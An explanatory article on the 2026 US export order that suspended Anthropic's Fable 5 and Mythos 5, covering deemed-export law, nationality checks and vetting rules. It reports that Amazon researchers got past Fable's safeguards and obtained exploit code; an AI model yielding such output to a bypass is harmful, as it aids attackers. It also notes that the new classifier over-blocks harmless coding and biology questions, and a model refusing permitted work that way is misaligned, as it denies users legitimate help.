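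Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

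The order took effect immediately. It did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company disabled both models for everyone that day, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Customers could still use its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

Talks began almost at once. Over the weekend more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

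| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Customers worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Listed organisations, as Anthropic restored their access |
| 1 July | Customers worldwide | A set of US organisations, with more under discussion |

Fable returned with an additional classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in over 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Customers who reached Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait a little longer for access.

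### Deemed exports

Export controls can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If an American company in Texas shows an Indian engineer the controlled designs for a missile part, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. The company may need the same licence it would need to send the designs there. The usual deemed export rule covers technology and source code, and it does not count permanent US residents as foreign.

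Lutnick applied the idea to people using a model over the internet, which was new. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud was not an export if the user received no code or controlled technology. An API customer receives answers but not the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it had none. CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy of the regulations included conditions under which approved foreign data centres could still offer API access to models.

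The government's position is easier to defend if the order controls what the model might produce. A working exploit or a detailed method of attack can be sensitive in the same way as a blueprint, whoever wrote it. Mayer Brown considers this a possible reading of the order, but the legal definition of technology requires that it be necessary to develop, produce or use some item, and the letter did not specify that item for the models. One Anthropic customer, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

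The order raised questions for downstream developers about people Anthropic had never dealt with. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every program that could call either model, including other suppliers' tools and software that automatically switches to the newest version. It then advised them to check whether foreign employees, contractors or affiliates could use those programs, to block or reroute the requests, and to record when they had done so.

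The order could be awkward even for the six-person bicycle shop if its bot ran on Fable. The shop might employ a Canadian mechanic and pay a freelancer in Brazil to maintain its website. Its chat window is also open to tourists, foreign students and anyone abroad who wants a bicycle part. Because Anthropic had shut Fable off, the shop would only have needed to switch the bot to Opus 4.8 and check that it still worked. If Anthropic had kept Fable running for Americans, the shop might have had to ask visitors for proof of nationality before the bot could answer their questions.

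### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic explained that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It knew where many requests came from, but location does not establish nationality. A German engineer working in Ohio has an American internet address, and an American on holiday in Spain has a Spanish one.

Anthropic had started asking for ID in April, but only from a small group of users. Checking everyone else's documents would have taken time, and many common documents lack the necessary information. A driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship, and a foreign passport doesn't show whether its holder is a permanent US resident, whom export law would normally treat like a citizen.

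Even a perfect check of account holders would have missed most of the people using the models. One employee may show a passport to open a company's API account, but the order also covered that employee's colleagues and possibly the customers who used the company's products. Anthropic therefore could not safely assume that an American company had only American users. If, for illustration, 5% of people working in the United States were foreign nationals under the order and companies hired without regard to nationality, a company with 20 employees would have about a 36% chance of having no foreign staff, and a company with 100 employees would have about a 0.6% chance.

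The order also left no room for error, because each foreign user Anthropic missed could count as an unlicensed export. A provider looking for spammers, by contrast, can accept that its check will miss some. Since Anthropic faced possible criminal penalties and had no time to prepare, a complete shutdown was the safest response.

Anthropic might have been able to restore access for some customers within days. American defence contractors, for example, already record which employees may see controlled technology, so Anthropic could have asked such companies to certify that only those employees would use the models. This would have helped a few large customers but excluded nearly everyone else, including the bicycle shop. Anthropic has not said whether it considered this option.

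The shutdown of Mythos shows that knowing the customer organisations wasn't enough either. Anthropic had chosen each of them, and there were few enough to contact individually, but large technology companies and banks employ many foreigners, as does Anthropic.

Lutnick's second letter dealt with this by naming approved organisations and expressly allowing their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own, to use Mythos. Anthropic could check an organisation's account against the list, and the organisation could rely on its ordinary staff log-ins. However, the exemption as Axios quoted it did not mention contractors or an organisation's customers, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. A list would not have worked for Fable, because the government could not have named every small business that used it.

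A provider could prepare for another such order by recording every user's nationality in advance, but it would have to collect passports from millions of people and make developers do the same for their own users. A more practical precaution is for developers to have a second model ready. During the 19-day outage, a shop that had already tested its bot on Opus 4.8 could have switched to it within minutes.

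### Was the order justified?

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. This concern was reasonable, because Anthropic says Mythos can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model, so only its safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. A foreign intelligence service could assign a team to defeating the safeguards, and it would still know about any software flaws it had found with the model after Anthropic fixed them. If the government had waited for proof that someone could defeat the safeguards, it might have acted too late.

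The administration also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns. Anthropic's published accounts do not settle that dispute, though they describe a quick effort to fix the problem after the order.

Anthropic objected mainly that the bypass was too minor to justify withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people. It had no evidence of a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, despite thousands of hours of testing before release. Amazon's technique got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's first statement mentioned only the search for minor, already known flaws, and the company did not mention the exploit until its fuller account on 30 June.

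Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models. All of them succeeded, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If a Chinese model could already do this, keeping Fable from foreigners would not have denied China much. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the government has published nothing that contradicts the results.

The disagreement is largely about how much a small bypass reveals. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It says Amazon's technique got only into this margin, so the bypass was poor evidence that anyone could reach the abilities behind it. The government could reply that an attacker who gets through the outer layer learns something about the inner ones. Anthropic concedes that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.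 But the same is true of its competitors' models, and the company argued that the government's standard would halt almost every new release in the industry.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a process with clear rules and technical evidence. The 12 June letter cited legal powers and a general risk without describing the bypass. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick had not explained why the restrictions were necessary. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026),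 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

Someone who shares the government's worry could still object to nationality as the test. Amazon's technique worked regardless of the user's nationality, so an American criminal could use it too. A foreign intelligence service could also borrow an American's identity or steal a company's API key. The government probably chose nationality because export controls give the Commerce Department power over transfers to foreigners but not over ordinary sales to Americans. The order got the safeguards fixed, but it was never tested as a way to screen customers because Anthropic could not apply it.

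The eventual fix was a new classifier that applies to everyone who uses Fable, not a system for vetting customers. It also interrupts harmless programming work more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reported that after the model returned, some users complained of blocked biology questions and tighter limits on coding. Honest customers lost access during the outage and then faced more false alarms.

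At the government's request, OpenAI first released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI told the government who the partners were. Vetting customers in advance avoided a sudden shutdown, because nobody else had yet built a product on the model, but it gave the selected companies a head start, as Project Glasswing had.

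### What the law requires now

No general law in the United States or the European Union requires a provider to verify the identity of every API customer. US sanctions forbid business with listed people and organisations, so providers screen customers' names, but the sanctions don't prescribe a particular identity check.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The plan can include customer vetting but doesn't have to. If it does, the state can fine the developer for failing to carry out the vetting it described, so a company might describe its checks vaguely to avoid committing itself. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports, and imposes no general duty to identify customers.

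The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but leaves them some choice about how. They must also give downstream developers information about the model, but they don't have to investigate those developers. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, comes closest to addressing vetting. It gives limiting API access to vetted users as one example of a safety measure, along with others such as filtering requests and training a model to refuse. A provider could choose different measures if they reduced the risk enough.

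US export law is the least predictable part of vetting. Lutnick withdrew the controls on Fable and Mythos but not the claim that API access can be an export. The November rule on data centres narrowed but did not abolish the bureau's old exemption for remote computing, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The same rule removed a separate control on model weights, the files that make up a trained model. A provider can therefore sell API access to most foreign customers today without checking their nationality, but the government might restrict its next model by letter.
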